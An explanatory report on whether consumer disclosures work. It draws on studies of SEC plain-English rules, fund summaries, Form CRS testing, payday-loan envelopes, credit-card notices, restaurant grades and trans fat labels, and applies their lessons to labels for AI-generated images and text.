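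### What the rule requires

Rule 421(d) requires plain English on a prospectus's covers and in its summary and risk factors. Companies must substantially follow six principles, including everyday words, the active voice and no multiple negatives. The invented sentence "Redemption shall not be refused except where notice has not been received" breaks at least three of them. "We will buy back your shares if you write to us first" means much the same without breaking any. The layout must also be easy to read. The SEC warned that setting a legal notice entirely in capitals makes it harder to read, not more prominent.

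Under Rule 421(b), the looser standard for the whole prospectus, writers must use descriptive headings and should avoid vague boilerplate, repetition and heavy reliance on defined terms. The SEC dropped proposals to limit the length of the summary, cap the number of risk factors and make companies rank them by importance. A company can therefore comply with a list of fifty risks in no particular order, as long as it describes each one clearly.

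Before adopting the rule, the SEC ran a pilot in which more than 75 companies volunteered to file plain-English documents. The SEC said the pilot affirmed its belief that plain English increases investors' understanding, but it based that conclusion on how the documents read rather than on a test of investors.

### Scoring the text

People easily confuse three claims about plain wording: that a text scores as readable, that readers understand it, and that they make better choices because of it. Researchers check readability by counting features of the text, understanding by asking questions with right answers, and choices by observing what people do. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another, because readers may lack the background to understand even a short sentence, and an investor who understands a fee may still ignore it.

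Most research on the SEC's rule concerns readability, because software can score thousands of filings. A common formula is the Fog Index, which roughly estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

Fog Index = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A text with 20-word sentences and 20 per cent long words scores 16, the level of a final-year university student. But Loughran and McDonald's *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014) shows that ordinary business words such as "company", "operations" and "management" dominate the count of long words in annual reports. If such words made up half the long words in this text, excluding them would lower the score to 12, the level of a final-year secondary school student.

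Loughran (2010), in *Measuring Readability in Financial Text*, presented an alternative measure of readability based on the SEC's plain-English guidance. McClane (2018), in *Regulating Substance Through Form*, explains how such a measure works. Software counts long sentences, legal jargon, superfluous words and the other features the SEC names. Because long sentences are far more common than double negatives, the software converts the counts to the same scale before combining them into one score.

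Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Regulation and financial disclosure*, analysed the text of prospectuses and annual reports from 1994 to 2009 and found that the SEC's plain English rule substantially changed how companies wrote. Annual reports changed too, although the SEC had only encouraged plain English in them. After 1998, companies were more likely to improve the style of an annual report before issuing new shares, which suggests they expected clearer writing to attract buyers. Better-governed companies were also more likely to comply.

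McClane found a similar improvement in 2,255 prospectuses for initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. Scores rose steeply after the SEC announced the rule in January 1998, even in sections the rule did not cover. But they peaked in mid-2000 and declined in most sections. In the section where managers discuss the company's results, they fell well below their pre-rule level. The rise and fall coincided with the dot-com boom and bust, which changed the kinds of company going public, though McClane adjusted for industry and offering size.

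The documents also got longer. The average IPO prospectus grew from just under 40,000 words in 1996 to just over 100,000 in 2010. At 250 words a minute, the reading time rose from less than three hours to more than six and a half, whether or not the sentences became plainer.

McClane found no sign that plain drafting raised legal fees or delayed deals, so cost doesn't explain the decline. Compliance may have slipped when the SEC turned to other matters, since a company that ignored the rule risked little more than critical comments from the agency's staff. A later campaign may even have backfired. In 2003 the SEC criticised boilerplate in the managers' discussion, and copying then increased more there than in other sections. Lawyers who expected closer scrutiny may have reused wording that had already passed review.

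Mutual funds, which pool investors' money, have a poor record too. The SEC extended plain English to the funds' summary prospectuses in 2008, according to its *Plain Writing Initiative* (2017). Tucker and Xia (2023), in *Promise & Peril of Plain English*, examined every fund summary filed between 2010 and 2020. The summaries were long, grew longer, and required a college reading level or higher. Common business words may have inflated the reading level, but they can't explain the length. Funds with good past returns tended to have summaries that were easier to read, while an increase in a fund's risk predicted a harder summary. Risky strategies may be harder to explain, but their investors most need a clear explanation.

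Lahtinen and Shipe (2017), in *Readability of financial advisor disclosures*, found that financial advisers' disclosures had become less readable over seven years by four measures.

Even when the wording improves, its effect on readers can be hard to predict. *The Inconsistent Effects of Plain English Disclosures on Nonprofessional Investors' Risk Judgments* (2018) reports an experiment with 359 ordinary investors who read about a company's risks in plain English or legalese. Compared with legalese, plain English made the risk from competition seem greater and a weakness in the company's financial controls seem smaller. It made no significant difference to how the investors judged the risk to information security. Because these judgements had no right answers, the experiment shows that wording changed people's reactions, but not whether it improved their understanding.

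### A shorter prospectus and the same portfolios

A mutual fund can now send investors a two-to-four-page summary instead of the full prospectus, which sometimes runs to hundreds of pages. While the SEC was still considering this change, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, tested whether the summary would change how people invest.

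In February 2008 researchers recruited 186 administrative, professional, clerical and technical staff at Harvard. Each participant divided an imaginary $100,000 among four stock funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds. The funds were real, and participants received 0.1 per cent of the final value of one of their portfolios, or about $100, on top of a $20 fee. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of 62: one received full prospectuses, one received summaries, and one received summaries with the option of requesting the full versions. Very few did, so the researchers combined the two summary groups in their analysis.

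People with summaries took an average of 22.5 minutes to choose their two portfolios, compared with 31.2 minutes for people with full prospectuses. The two groups did not differ significantly in their portfolios' fees or past returns, or in their confidence in those portfolios. The sample was small, but for stock funds the results make it unlikely that the summaries reduced total fees by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

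The experiment also tested whether people avoided loads, the sales charges that some funds take when an investor buys or sells. Half the participants would receive a payment based on their portfolio's value after one month, and the other half after one year. Over a month, a load is very hard to earn back. To make up for a 2 per cent load, a fund would have to outgrow a fund without one by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98 in that month. Over a year, that pace would compound to

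(1 ÷ 0.98)¹² ≈ 1.27

or an advantage of about 27 per cent, which no one could reasonably expect. People with the one-month horizon nevertheless chose funds with average loads of 3 per cent, about 2 percentage points more than the cheapest combination available. The summary didn't help them avoid this mistake.

Two per cent of $100,000 is $2,000, but at the experiment's payment rate a participant lost only about $2 by ignoring loads. Some may have decided that $2 wasn't worth the effort. However, when participants rated 11 factors in their decisions, fees came sixth in every group, well behind past performance. Many apparently saw the fees and gave them too little weight, a problem that clearer wording alone might not solve.

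Saving nearly nine minutes without making anyone's choice noticeably worse is still a benefit. A summary might also be read by investors who would skip the full prospectus. Beshears and colleagues cite an industry survey in which two-thirds of investors did not read the prospectus before buying a fund. Their own participants had the documents in front of them and time to read.

### Experts who read for everyone else

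A prospectus can help people who never open it. McClane points out that in most IPOs, few of the first buyers are ordinary individuals. Pension funds, mutual funds and hedge funds employ people to read at least part of the prospectus, and the funds' demand helps set the price. Analysts pass information on to other investors. Tucker and Xia add that analysts at the research company Morningstar and the people responsible for workplace pension plans use fund summaries. Journalists and personal advisers can also pass information on to their readers and clients. Plain drafting may also produce new information, because a lawyer who replaces a stock sentence about competition has to find out who the competitors are.

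The evidence for this argument is mixed. McClane looked at how much share prices rose on the first day of trading, since a large rise often indicates that investors were unsure what the company was worth. Companies whose prospectuses contained more copied language had larger rises, but the plain-English score was not significantly related to the size of the rise. Professionals may therefore benefit more from specific information than from short sentences. The link with copied language could also exist because weaker companies copy more, although McClane adjusted for several signs of a company's quality.

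Experts may even find some boilerplate useful. In *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate*, Tucker, Smelcer and Xia studied 23,828 fund summaries and argue that standard wording makes any departure from it more meaningful. An expert who compares hundreds of funds can spot those departures, but someone reading a single summary can't tell which wording is standard.

Ordinary investors may also benefit directly. Loughran reported that small investors traded more in companies with more readable annual reports. But they didn't necessarily trade better, and companies that write clearly may attract small investors for other reasons.

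### Testing Form CRS

Expert readers are little help when a disclosure is meant to help people choose an expert. In April 2018 the SEC proposed Form CRS, a short summary of how brokers differ from investment advisers. Typically, a broker earns money on each transaction, while an adviser charges a percentage of the client's assets. An adviser also has a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first. The SEC proposed a separate "best interest" standard for brokers.

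The SEC commissioned the research organisation RAND to test a sample disclosure form for brokers and advisers. InvestmentNews' *SEC tests show investors don't understand disclosure form for brokers, advisers* (2018) reports that, of 1,816 people surveyed, nearly 90 per cent said the form would help them make informed decisions, and 75 per cent said it helped them understand key terms and conflicts of interest. Respondents were judging their own understanding, which RAND's *Investor Testing of Form CRS Relationship Summary* (2018) calls "self-assessed comprehension".

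RAND also interviewed people in depth, with much less encouraging results. Some participants never grasped the difference between brokers and advisers. Others understood individual sections but couldn't combine them. In a letter to the SEC, the Consumer Federation of America (2018) highlights one person who seemed to understand the section on fees. Asked later which professional had an incentive to encourage frequent trading, this person chose the adviser, although the broker earns money from each trade.

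The same letter shows how a survey can make a form look easier than it is. For the section on types of service, 77.8 per cent of respondents chose "very easy", "easy" or "just right", but only 32.3 per cent chose "very easy" or "easy". Respondents who found the section easy may still have misunderstood it.

The design firm Kleimann Communications found that plain wording could mislead people when it conducted separate 90-minute interviews for the Consumer Federation and other groups. *Independent Testing Shows SEC's Proposed Customer Relationship Summary Form May Add to Investor Confusion* (2018) reports that most participants had little or no understanding of the legal term "fiduciary" and were more comfortable with the everyday phrase "best interest". Some therefore wrongly thought that the broker offered them better protection.

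The groups behind these interviews wanted stricter rules for brokers, so they had a reason to emphasise confusion. RAND had no such reason and found similar problems. Neither set of interviews can show how common each misunderstanding was among investors generally, and both concerned a draft that the SEC later revised. But they do show that the survey's approval ratings were a poor guide to understanding. Others interpreted RAND's work more favourably, and the trade publication PLANADVISER covered it under the headline *SEC Publishes Favorable CRS Form User Testing Results*. The professional body CFA Institute asked for more comprehension testing in Schacht and Rittenhouse's *Comment Letter on Investor Testing of Form CRS Relationship Summary* (2019).

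People can like a disclosure for reasons that defeat its purpose. The section on conflicts of interest was supposed to make readers more careful, but some of RAND's interviewees found it reassuring because they took it as a sign that the firm was honest.

### What surveys about AI labels can measure

The same gap can appear in polls about AI labels. If most people say they want AI-generated content labeled, legislators learn that there is demand for labels. That is a legitimate reason to require them if the aim is to satisfy people's wish to know how content was made, but it isn't evidence that people would understand the labels or be harder to deceive.

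Legislators learn even less from a general question about AI labels than the SEC learned from RAND's survey. RAND's respondents at least judged a particular form. People asked about labels in general have to imagine one, and two people who both say yes may have different labels in mind. One may want a warning that a video is false and the other a note about the software used to make it, and no single label would give both of them what they asked for.

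Showing people an actual label solves that problem, but people who say a label is clear may still misunderstand it. The European Commission's icon tests relied partly on whether people said the icons were clear, and in MediaScience's study viewers preferred the icon that informed them least. Researchers could instead ask the same people whether a label is clear and then what it means. Suppose 85 per cent call a label clear but only 45 per cent explain it correctly. Of every 100 people, 55 have misunderstood the label, and at most 15 of those said it was unclear. At least 40 therefore called the label clear but misunderstood it, and researchers who asked only about clarity would count them all as successes.

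## What people take an AI label to mean

Before researchers can score people's explanations of a label, they have to decide which explanation is correct. That is hard for "AI-generated", because people can take it to mean at least six different things. If the label appears under a picture of a burning hotel, one viewer may conclude that AI made the whole picture, and another that someone edited a real photograph with AI. Others may decide that there was no fire, that the person who posted the picture wants to deceive them, that the picture is low-effort filler, or that the platform has checked it. The label's literal meaning is only that AI made the picture. Even that can be wrong, because platforms have put similar labels on real photographs with small edits.

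### Words people connect with AI

Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, an article from MIT's business school, summarises a 2023 survey that later studies build on. Epstein and colleagues assigned one of nine terms to each of more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Participants read descriptions of 20 types of content and decided whether their term applied to each.

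People connected "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made using AI. They connected "deepfake" and "manipulated" most closely with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. "Edited", "synthetic" and "not real" fit neither category well. Chinese speakers associated "artificial" with human involvement, while speakers of the other languages studied associated it with automation.

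The survey was a good starting point, but viewers have the opposite task of working out from the term what the content is. Someone who thinks "AI generated" covers both an invented street and a retouched photograph of a real one can't tell from the label which they are looking at. In *Unmasking AI*, Burrus, Curtis and Herman (2024) also warned designers not to assume that the average person knows exactly what generative AI involves.

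Later researchers put labels on actual pictures. In August 2024, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, showed 911 people eight images in the style of social media posts. Four were real, and four were deepfakes or otherwise made or edited with AI. A control group saw no labels, and ten other groups each saw a different label design on all eight images, including the real ones. The designs varied in tone, icon and colour, position, and amount of detail.

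All ten labels made people more likely to believe that AI had made or significantly altered the images. "Made with AI" at the bottom of the picture did best, with an average belief of 3.5 on a five-point scale, and the same words with a diamond icon above the picture scored 3.46. Labels with the word "deepfake" did worse, and some participants complained that the word didn't make clear whether a person or AI had made the image. That fits the 2023 finding that people connect "deepfake" with deception more than with AI.

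Participants most trusted a detailed label modelled on Content Credentials, an industry format for showing a file's history, but it was among the weaker designs at conveying that AI was involved. Some thought there was too much to read.

The experiment is less useful for choosing between positions or icons. Most designs differed in several ways at once, so "Made with AI" at the bottom of the picture may have led because of its wording, its position or both. Design also explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The more important result may be that people also believed the labels on real photographs. One participant wrote that the label made them doubt photos that had seemed genuine. Viewers will apparently accept a wrong label about as readily as a right one, which makes platforms' mistakes more serious.

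### From "made with AI" to "false"

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. However, participants didn't simply take the label to mean "false". The paper reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain.

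In the second experiment, the researchers looked for the reason by giving participants different definitions of "AI-generated", according to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*. The definitions ranged from the weakest, in which AI had only improved the article's clarity and style, to the strongest, in which it had chosen the topic and written everything. People became sceptical if they received the strongest definition or none, but not if they received the weakest. Without a definition, then, they seem to assume that AI did the whole job.

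Wittenberg and colleagues found signs of a similar leap with images. In their second experiment, 4,356 Americans each saw one misleading AI-generated image. Those who saw it with a label then rated how much the label had helped them understand two things, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent").

| Wording of the label | How the content was made | Whether it was true or false |
|---|---|---|
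| Generated using artificial intelligence | 3.51 | 3.29 |
| Edited or digitally altered | 3.10 | 3.34 |
| Could mislead people | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| Generated using AI, and could mislead people | 3.35 | 3.30 |
| Edited or altered, and could mislead people | 3.00 | 3.26 |

The ratings for how the content was made are what one would expect. Surprisingly, though, people found "generated using artificial intelligence" more helpful for judging truth than an explicit warning that the image could mislead, perhaps because "could" is vague. These ratings are people's opinions of their own understanding, which can be unreliable, but they suggest that many viewers treat information about how an image was made as information about whether it is true.

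Every image in that experiment was misleading, so viewers who made this inference were right. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which the inference could also be wrong. Its 1,354 participants judged 24 posts, some of which illustrated a true claim with an AI-generated picture. The researchers told the groups who saw labels that the platform was marking images that might be AI-generated. These groups were still less likely than the control group to believe true claims with AI-generated pictures, as if the label were a warning about the claim itself.

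A label can also affect what people think of a work's quality and its maker. Before the survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five focus groups with 18 people from Europe and the United States. Half said they would view an image more negatively if it had an AI label, and some preferred to support human artists. People can legitimately use a process label to act on that preference, but only if AI replaced an artist's work. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) describe an artist who faced a backlash for using AI to adjust the colours of an animation. Another artist thought the general AI label had overshadowed the rest of the work.

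Viewers may also overestimate how much checking a label involves. When Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked how platforms might identify AI images, many participants named detection software, while only a few mentioned metadata. Some were surprised that a genuine photograph could be labelled by mistake. Platforms leave much of the labelling to creators, and nobody may have checked what the creators declare. TikTok describes a separate "creator label", according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies, but the distinction helps only viewers who know it exists.

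### Process labels and harm labels in four cases

Neither a process label nor a label that warns of the danger directly is enough on its own, as four invented posts show. People draw conclusions about truth from a process label, which is a reason to consider labeling the danger instead.

| Post | Process label: "AI-generated" | Harm label: "May mislead" |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-made landscape offered as wallpaper | Accurate, and useful to anyone wondering where the place is | Wrong, and unfair to the person who made it |
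| An AI-made video of a minister resigning, posted as news | Accurate, but viewers must decide for themselves whether the minister resigned | Accurate, but with no explanation of the problem |
| A genuine photograph of an old flood, with a caption dating it to yesterday | Wrong, and damaging to a real photograph | Accurate, but viewers may think the photograph is fake |
| A real news photograph from which an AI tool removed a lamp post | Misleading, because the scene came from a camera | Usually wrong |

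The process label works for the landscape as long as viewers don't take it as a warning. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) argues that artists and teachers may avoid AI tools altogether if audiences mistake their use for deception. It recommends judging content by its truthfulness and intent rather than by its technical origin.

The minister's video is the case that legislators usually have in mind, and a label that combines both messages makes sense for it. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiment, adding the warning to "generated using artificial intelligence" left the label conveying almost as much about how the image was made. But if the minister really did resign and a broadcaster used AI to dub the speech into another language, "AI-generated" might persuade viewers that the resignation never happened. The broadcaster could avoid this with a few more words, such as "voice translated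 with AI".

The flood photograph needs a harm label, because the deception didn't involve AI. The label should show that the caption is wrong, for example with "This photo is from 2015". If the label is only the word "false", readers can't tell whether the image, the date or the place is wrong.

The label "edited with AI" would be accurate for the retouched photograph, but it would be just as accurate if the edit had reversed the picture's meaning, so viewers need to know what changed.

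Platforms still have a practical reason to prefer process labels. Software can apply one automatically when it finds a marking in the file, whereas a harm label requires someone to establish what is true. Many people don't want platforms to decide that. Half of the participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups worried that whoever controlled labelling might abuse it, and some suspected that companies would push their own agenda. A workable approach would be to use process labels routinely and add a harm label only where a fact-checker has identified a specific falsehood. Process labels would then need wording that doesn't sound like an accusation, which Meta found difficult.

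### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In April 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would label photos created with AI tools "Made with AI". Within months, photographers and other users were complaining about labels on real photographs. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* reports that people had triggered the label by using a generative tool for minor edits, such as extending a background, and felt that Meta was punishing them for it. Meta responded by changing the wording to "AI info".

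The episode shows how a definition that works for software can mislead people. Meta's system could reasonably count any sign of a generative tool as AI involvement, but viewers were likely to read "Made with AI" as a description of the entire picture, as Altay and Gilardi's participants apparently did with headlines. A photographer who took a real photograph and then used a generative tool to widen the sky slightly would seem to have invented the scene.

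The "AI info" label solved the photographers' problem mainly by being less specific. Gamage and colleagues point out that the new wording doesn't specify whether someone edited the content or created it from scratch. A wholly invented picture and a slightly widened photograph can carry the same label. It is no longer wrong about the photograph, but it is less useful on the invented picture, where viewers need it most.

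Vague wording may also put people off content. In two experiments with 760 people, Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026, *The Paradox of AI Content Labeling*) found that ambiguous AI labels made people more inclined to avoid content than clear labels or no label did. They attribute this to the discomfort of conflicting information. Meta could have kept "Made with AI" for wholly generated pictures and used "Edited with AI" for the rest, but it would then have had to tell the two apart and decide how small an edit could go unlabelled.

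### How much AI is enough

*There are lots of ways to label AI content*, by First Draft, an organisation that worked on misinformation, raised early on the question of how much use of AI should require a label. AI already plays some part in nearly all the information people see, so a rule requiring a label for every use would eventually apply to almost everything.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pictures are wholly AI-generated and that people have used AI to edit another 50. A label for any use of AI appears on 100 pictures, and a viewer who takes it to mean "wholly AI-generated" is right half the time. Now suppose that AI editing becomes routine and people use it on 750 of the 950 pictures that are not wholly AI-generated. The label appears on 800 pictures, and the same viewer is right about 6 per cent of the time (50 ÷ 800). The most natural reading of the label has become almost useless, even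 though nobody has changed the label or applied it wrongly.

Platforms try to avoid this by asking for labels only when AI generated the content or changed it substantially. TikTok's creator label is for content that AI "completely generated or significantly edited", and YouTube asks creators to declare realistic content that they have "meaningfully altered" or generated. Neither "significantly" nor "meaningfully" is precise enough to settle hard cases. One creator in LeeYouk and Karahalios's study, who made finance posts for a magazine-style Instagram account, used AI to extend images to fit the layout. The creator considered this too minor to disclose and feared that viewers who saw a label would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. After discussing possible misuse, the creator became less sure that routine edits should be exempt.

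Ordinary users don't agree on a threshold for labeling either. In the focus groups, a few people thought that filters and background improvements needed no label, since photographers had used conventional filters for years without one. Others wanted a label on every AI edit, because even a subtle change can alter an image's meaning and the effect is hard to measure. Most eventually decided that all AI-generated images should carry a label, largely because they couldn't agree on another threshold.

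A threshold based on meaning would last longer than one based on tools. The EU's definition of a deepfake comes close to this, because it depends on whether the result would falsely appear authentic. Under such a rule, the spread of AI editing doesn't by itself increase the number of labels. But viewers don't know the rule. When they see "AI" on a picture, they can't tell that someone has judged it capable of deceiving them, or that this sets it apart from the many unlabelled pictures that AI also helped to make.

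### Graded labels and the European icons

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment gives the best reason to think that grading labels by how much AI contributed could help, because participants stopped being sceptical once they learned that AI had only polished the text. But the participants had received an explanation, and few people scrolling through a feed will stop to read one.

LeeYouk and Karahalios built a prototype that gives viewers a much fuller account of how an image was made. Creators can declare which AI techniques they used and why, attach the original image and mark the altered regions. Viewers can blur those regions or look at the creator's past disclosures. The researchers tested it with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Viewers said they became more aware of partial edits. Even when they approved of the disclosure,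 they didn't always trust the content more. That is encouraging, because an honest account of how a picture was made doesn't prove that what it shows is true. The study was too small to show how ordinary users would behave, and most creators probably wouldn't fill in so many details for every post.

*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice encourages providers to record the type of operation in the metadata of manipulated content. If that record stayed with the file, a platform's software could turn it into a short phrase, such as "background extended with AI", without asking the creator.

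Two of the three European icons offer a simpler grading, with one for generated content and one for modified content. The third contains only "AI", and Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* explains that deployers can combine it with an interactive layer that gives more detail. One participant in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups worried that separate labels for generated and edited images might make the system too complex. Two categories are probably manageable, though people still have to learn that the "AI" icon can mean either.

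In the European Commission's user tests, the label's icon alone made almost no difference to how people perceived the content, according to *A label does not change behavior*, a newsletter article on behavioural design. Their interpretation changed only when specific text such as "voices generated by AI" appeared with the icon. This account is second-hand, but it fits the Commission's own statement that designs with a clear word did better.

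The Commission does not appear to have published a test that scored how accurately people understand the icons. The plain "AI" icon most needs one, because Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that people without an explanation will assume AI made all of the content. If they do, a publisher could follow the code's design rules exactly and still leave readers with the false impression that provoked the complaints to Meta.

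## When consumer disclosures change behaviour

People can understand a disclosure and still not change their behaviour. In Beshears and colleagues' experiment, investors who read short fund summaries chose much the same funds as those with the full prospectus. Lenders' records offer stronger evidence on this point than a laboratory experiment can, because they show what customers did with their own money after seeing a notice.

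### Adding up the fees on a payday loan

A payday loan is a small loan that falls due on the borrower's next payday. American lenders in 2008 typically charged a fee of $15 to $17 for every $100. That looks like a moderate interest rate, but it usually pays for only about two weeks. For a fee of $17 per $100, the APR is

17 per cent × 365 ÷ 14 ≈ 443 per cent

Many payday borrowers can't repay on time and pay another fee to renew the loan. At $15 per $100, a borrower who keeps renewing a $300 loan pays $45 every two weeks. After three months, the borrower has paid $270 in fees and still owes the original $300.

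Payday lenders already had to disclose the APR. Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested whether presenting the cost differently would change borrowers' behaviour. At 77 shops in 11 states, a large national chain gave customers their cash in either an ordinary envelope or one of three printed versions. The researchers varied the envelope at random by shop and day. Of the 6,538 people who borrowed on those days, 1,441 agreed to take part, and the lender supplied their borrowing records for about four months afterwards.

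| What the envelope showed | Change in the chance of borrowing in a later pay cycle | Change in the amount borrowed per pay cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar fees on a $300 loan, from two weeks ($45) to three months ($270), beside those on a credit card ($2.50 to $15) | −5.9 points | −$55 |
| The APR of a payday loan (443%) beside those of a car loan (18%), a credit card (16%) and a subprime mortgage (10%) | −3.5 points | −$38 |
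| How many times people typically renew a payday loan before repaying it | −3.7 points | −$28 |

People with the ordinary envelope borrowed in 54 per cent of later pay cycles. The dollar version cut that rate by about 6 percentage points, or 11 per cent, though the plausible range is wide, from roughly 1 to 10 points. It was the only version with a consistently significant effect on how often people borrowed, but the researchers couldn't rule out that all three versions worked equally well. Some customers also received a savings planner to stick on the refrigerator, which did not reduce their borrowing.

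A later phone survey of 185 participants suggests why adding up the fees helped. About half said they didn't know the APR on a typical payday loan, and many of the others gave a figure close to the fee, such as 17 per cent. When asked what it costs to borrow $300 for three months, most of those who answered gave the fee for a single pay cycle, a mistake the dollar envelope corrected.

The disclosures worked least well among borrowers with a college degree, who may have needed the arithmetic less. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a blog post on the experiment, adds that they changed nothing for people whose loans were large relative to their income. Someone who owes $500 out of a $900 pay cheque may understand the fees and still be unable to avoid the next one.

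The records came from one chain, so some participants could have borrowed from a competitor instead. Bertrand and Morse found that the dollar envelope had an equally large effect at shops with few or no competitors nearby, though those groups were small. The researchers leave open whether the people who kept borrowing had good reasons or needed a stronger warning.

### A repayment notice and a limit on fees

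The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 combined a new notice with limits on fees, so the two can be compared. Since February 2010, monthly statements have had to show how long it would take to clear the balance by paying only the minimum, and what monthly payment would clear it in 36 months. On a $2,000 balance at the average interest rate of the time, the 36-month payment was roughly $70, while a typical minimum was $40.

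*Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, by Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, studied 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks. The researchers compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover. The share of accounts paying close to the amount that would clear the balance in 36 months rose from 5.3 per cent by 0.4 percentage points, or one account in 250. (Their 2013 working paper put the rise at 0.5 points.) They found no change in overall payments and estimated that the notice saved cardholders at most $57 million a year in interest.

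The limits on fees saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year, about 200 times as much as the notice did. Banks could no longer charge customers for exceeding their credit limit unless the customer had agreed to such fees beforehand, and the usual late fee fell from about $40 to $25, or $35 for repeated lateness. Critics had expected banks to recover the money through higher interest rates. Agarwal and colleagues' best estimate is that banks recovered none of it, although the data are consistent with their recovering up to 61 per cent. If they did recover that much, the fee limits still saved about $4.6 billion a year, or 80 times as much as the notice.

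The notice had two specific weaknesses. At least half of the accounts were already on course to clear their balance within 15 months, so the payment it suggested was lower than what those customers were already paying. Many customers who banked online never saw the notice, because their bank put it only in a PDF copy of the statement. A better-placed notice might have had more effect, but the effect would have had to be vastly larger to match that of the fee limits.

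### Restaurant grades and trans fat

A disclosure can also help people who never read it if it leads sellers to improve what they sell. The best-known example began in November 1997, when a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, Los Angeles County began issuing letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results at the door.

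In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie found that restaurant hygiene grades raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. A restaurant's score had no effect on its revenue before the grades were introduced, but afterwards an A brought in 5 per cent more than a B. Since inspectors might have become more lenient, Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness, and found that the grades had reduced them by 20 per cent.

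Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials and commentators often cited that drop in illness when arguing for them. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that Southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak a few years before the grades, and that hospital admissions in Los Angeles were already falling when grading began. The original method also found the same "effect" in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

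Jin and Leslie replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to central and northern California. They acknowledged that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene there too. That is possible, but the neighbouring counties are the fairer comparison because they had the same outbreak. There is therefore no convincing evidence that the grades prevented illness.

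The challenge also weakens the evidence that hygiene improved. Ho and colleagues did not dispute the rise in scores, but the drop in illness was Jin and Leslie's main reason for thinking that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. Research by Ho, cited by the Transparency Policy Project, found that inspectors elsewhere were unreliable, with grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. The evidence that customers responded to the grades is stronger.

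Trans fat labelling gives clearer evidence that sellers changed their products. Trans fat contributes to heart disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required American food companies to state the amount on packaged food since 2006. *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods* (Otite, Jacobson and colleagues, 2013) followed 270 products that contained at least half a gram per serving in 2007. By 2011, manufacturers had reduced the amount in 66 per cent of them, and the average had fallen from 1.9 to 0.9 grams. People who bought the reformulated products ate less trans fat whether or not they had read the label.

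Progress slowed sharply, from a 30 per cent reduction in the first year to 3 per cent in the last. Some manufacturers also took advantage of a rule that lets them print "0 g" for trans fat on anything with less than half a gram. Of the 146 products that dropped below that threshold, half still contained partially hydrogenated oil, the main source of artificial trans fat.

Labels were not the only pressure on manufacturers. *Intake of trans-fats among US youth declined from 1999–2000 to 2009–2010* reports that the share of Americans living under a local restriction on these oils in restaurants and similar places rose from 3 to 20 per cent between 2007 and 2010. According to the Center for Science in the Public Interest's *FDA*, about 85 per cent of artificial trans fat had gone by 2015 because of labels, lawsuits and local bans. The FDA then decided that the oils were no longer generally recognised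 as safe. Manufacturers had to stop adding them to most foods by June 2018, according to the agency's *Trans Fat*.

Other food labels have changed products much less. *Nutritional Content, Labelling and Marketing of Breakfast Cereals on the Belgian Market* cites a Chilean study in which companies cut nutrients such as sugar and salt by no more than 5 per cent ahead of a new labelling law, and a New Zealand study that also found small changes. Manufacturers could often replace trans fat with another fat, but it is probably harder to remove much of the sugar from a breakfast cereal without customers noticing.

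### What would improve if AI content had a bad mark

Sellers improve a product when the extra profit exceeds the cost. Suppose a restaurant with a B hygiene grade has annual sales of $400,000 and keeps 30 cents of each additional dollar as profit. If an A would raise sales by 5 per cent, it would add $6,000 a year in profit, and the owner would spend up to that amount each year on better refrigeration and training to get it. Everyone who eats there may benefit, even if only some customers care about the grade.

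A restaurant owner would rather get an A for hygiene without paying to improve the kitchen. A grading scheme therefore works only if improving the kitchen is easier than obtaining a false grade, which is why an inspector awards the grade. The creator of an AI video can avoid a label far more easily, by not declaring the use of AI or by removing the marking from the file. Someone who makes a fake to deceive people also can't respond to a label by improving the content, because its purpose is to deceive.

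AI labels may lead honest creators to use less AI without reducing deception. If labels drive viewers away, creators could replace AI images with photographs, or keep their use of AI just below the level that requires a label, much as food companies kept trans fat below the half-gram labelling threshold. An advertiser could avoid the label by making the same misleading picture by hand, and the audience would be just as deceived.

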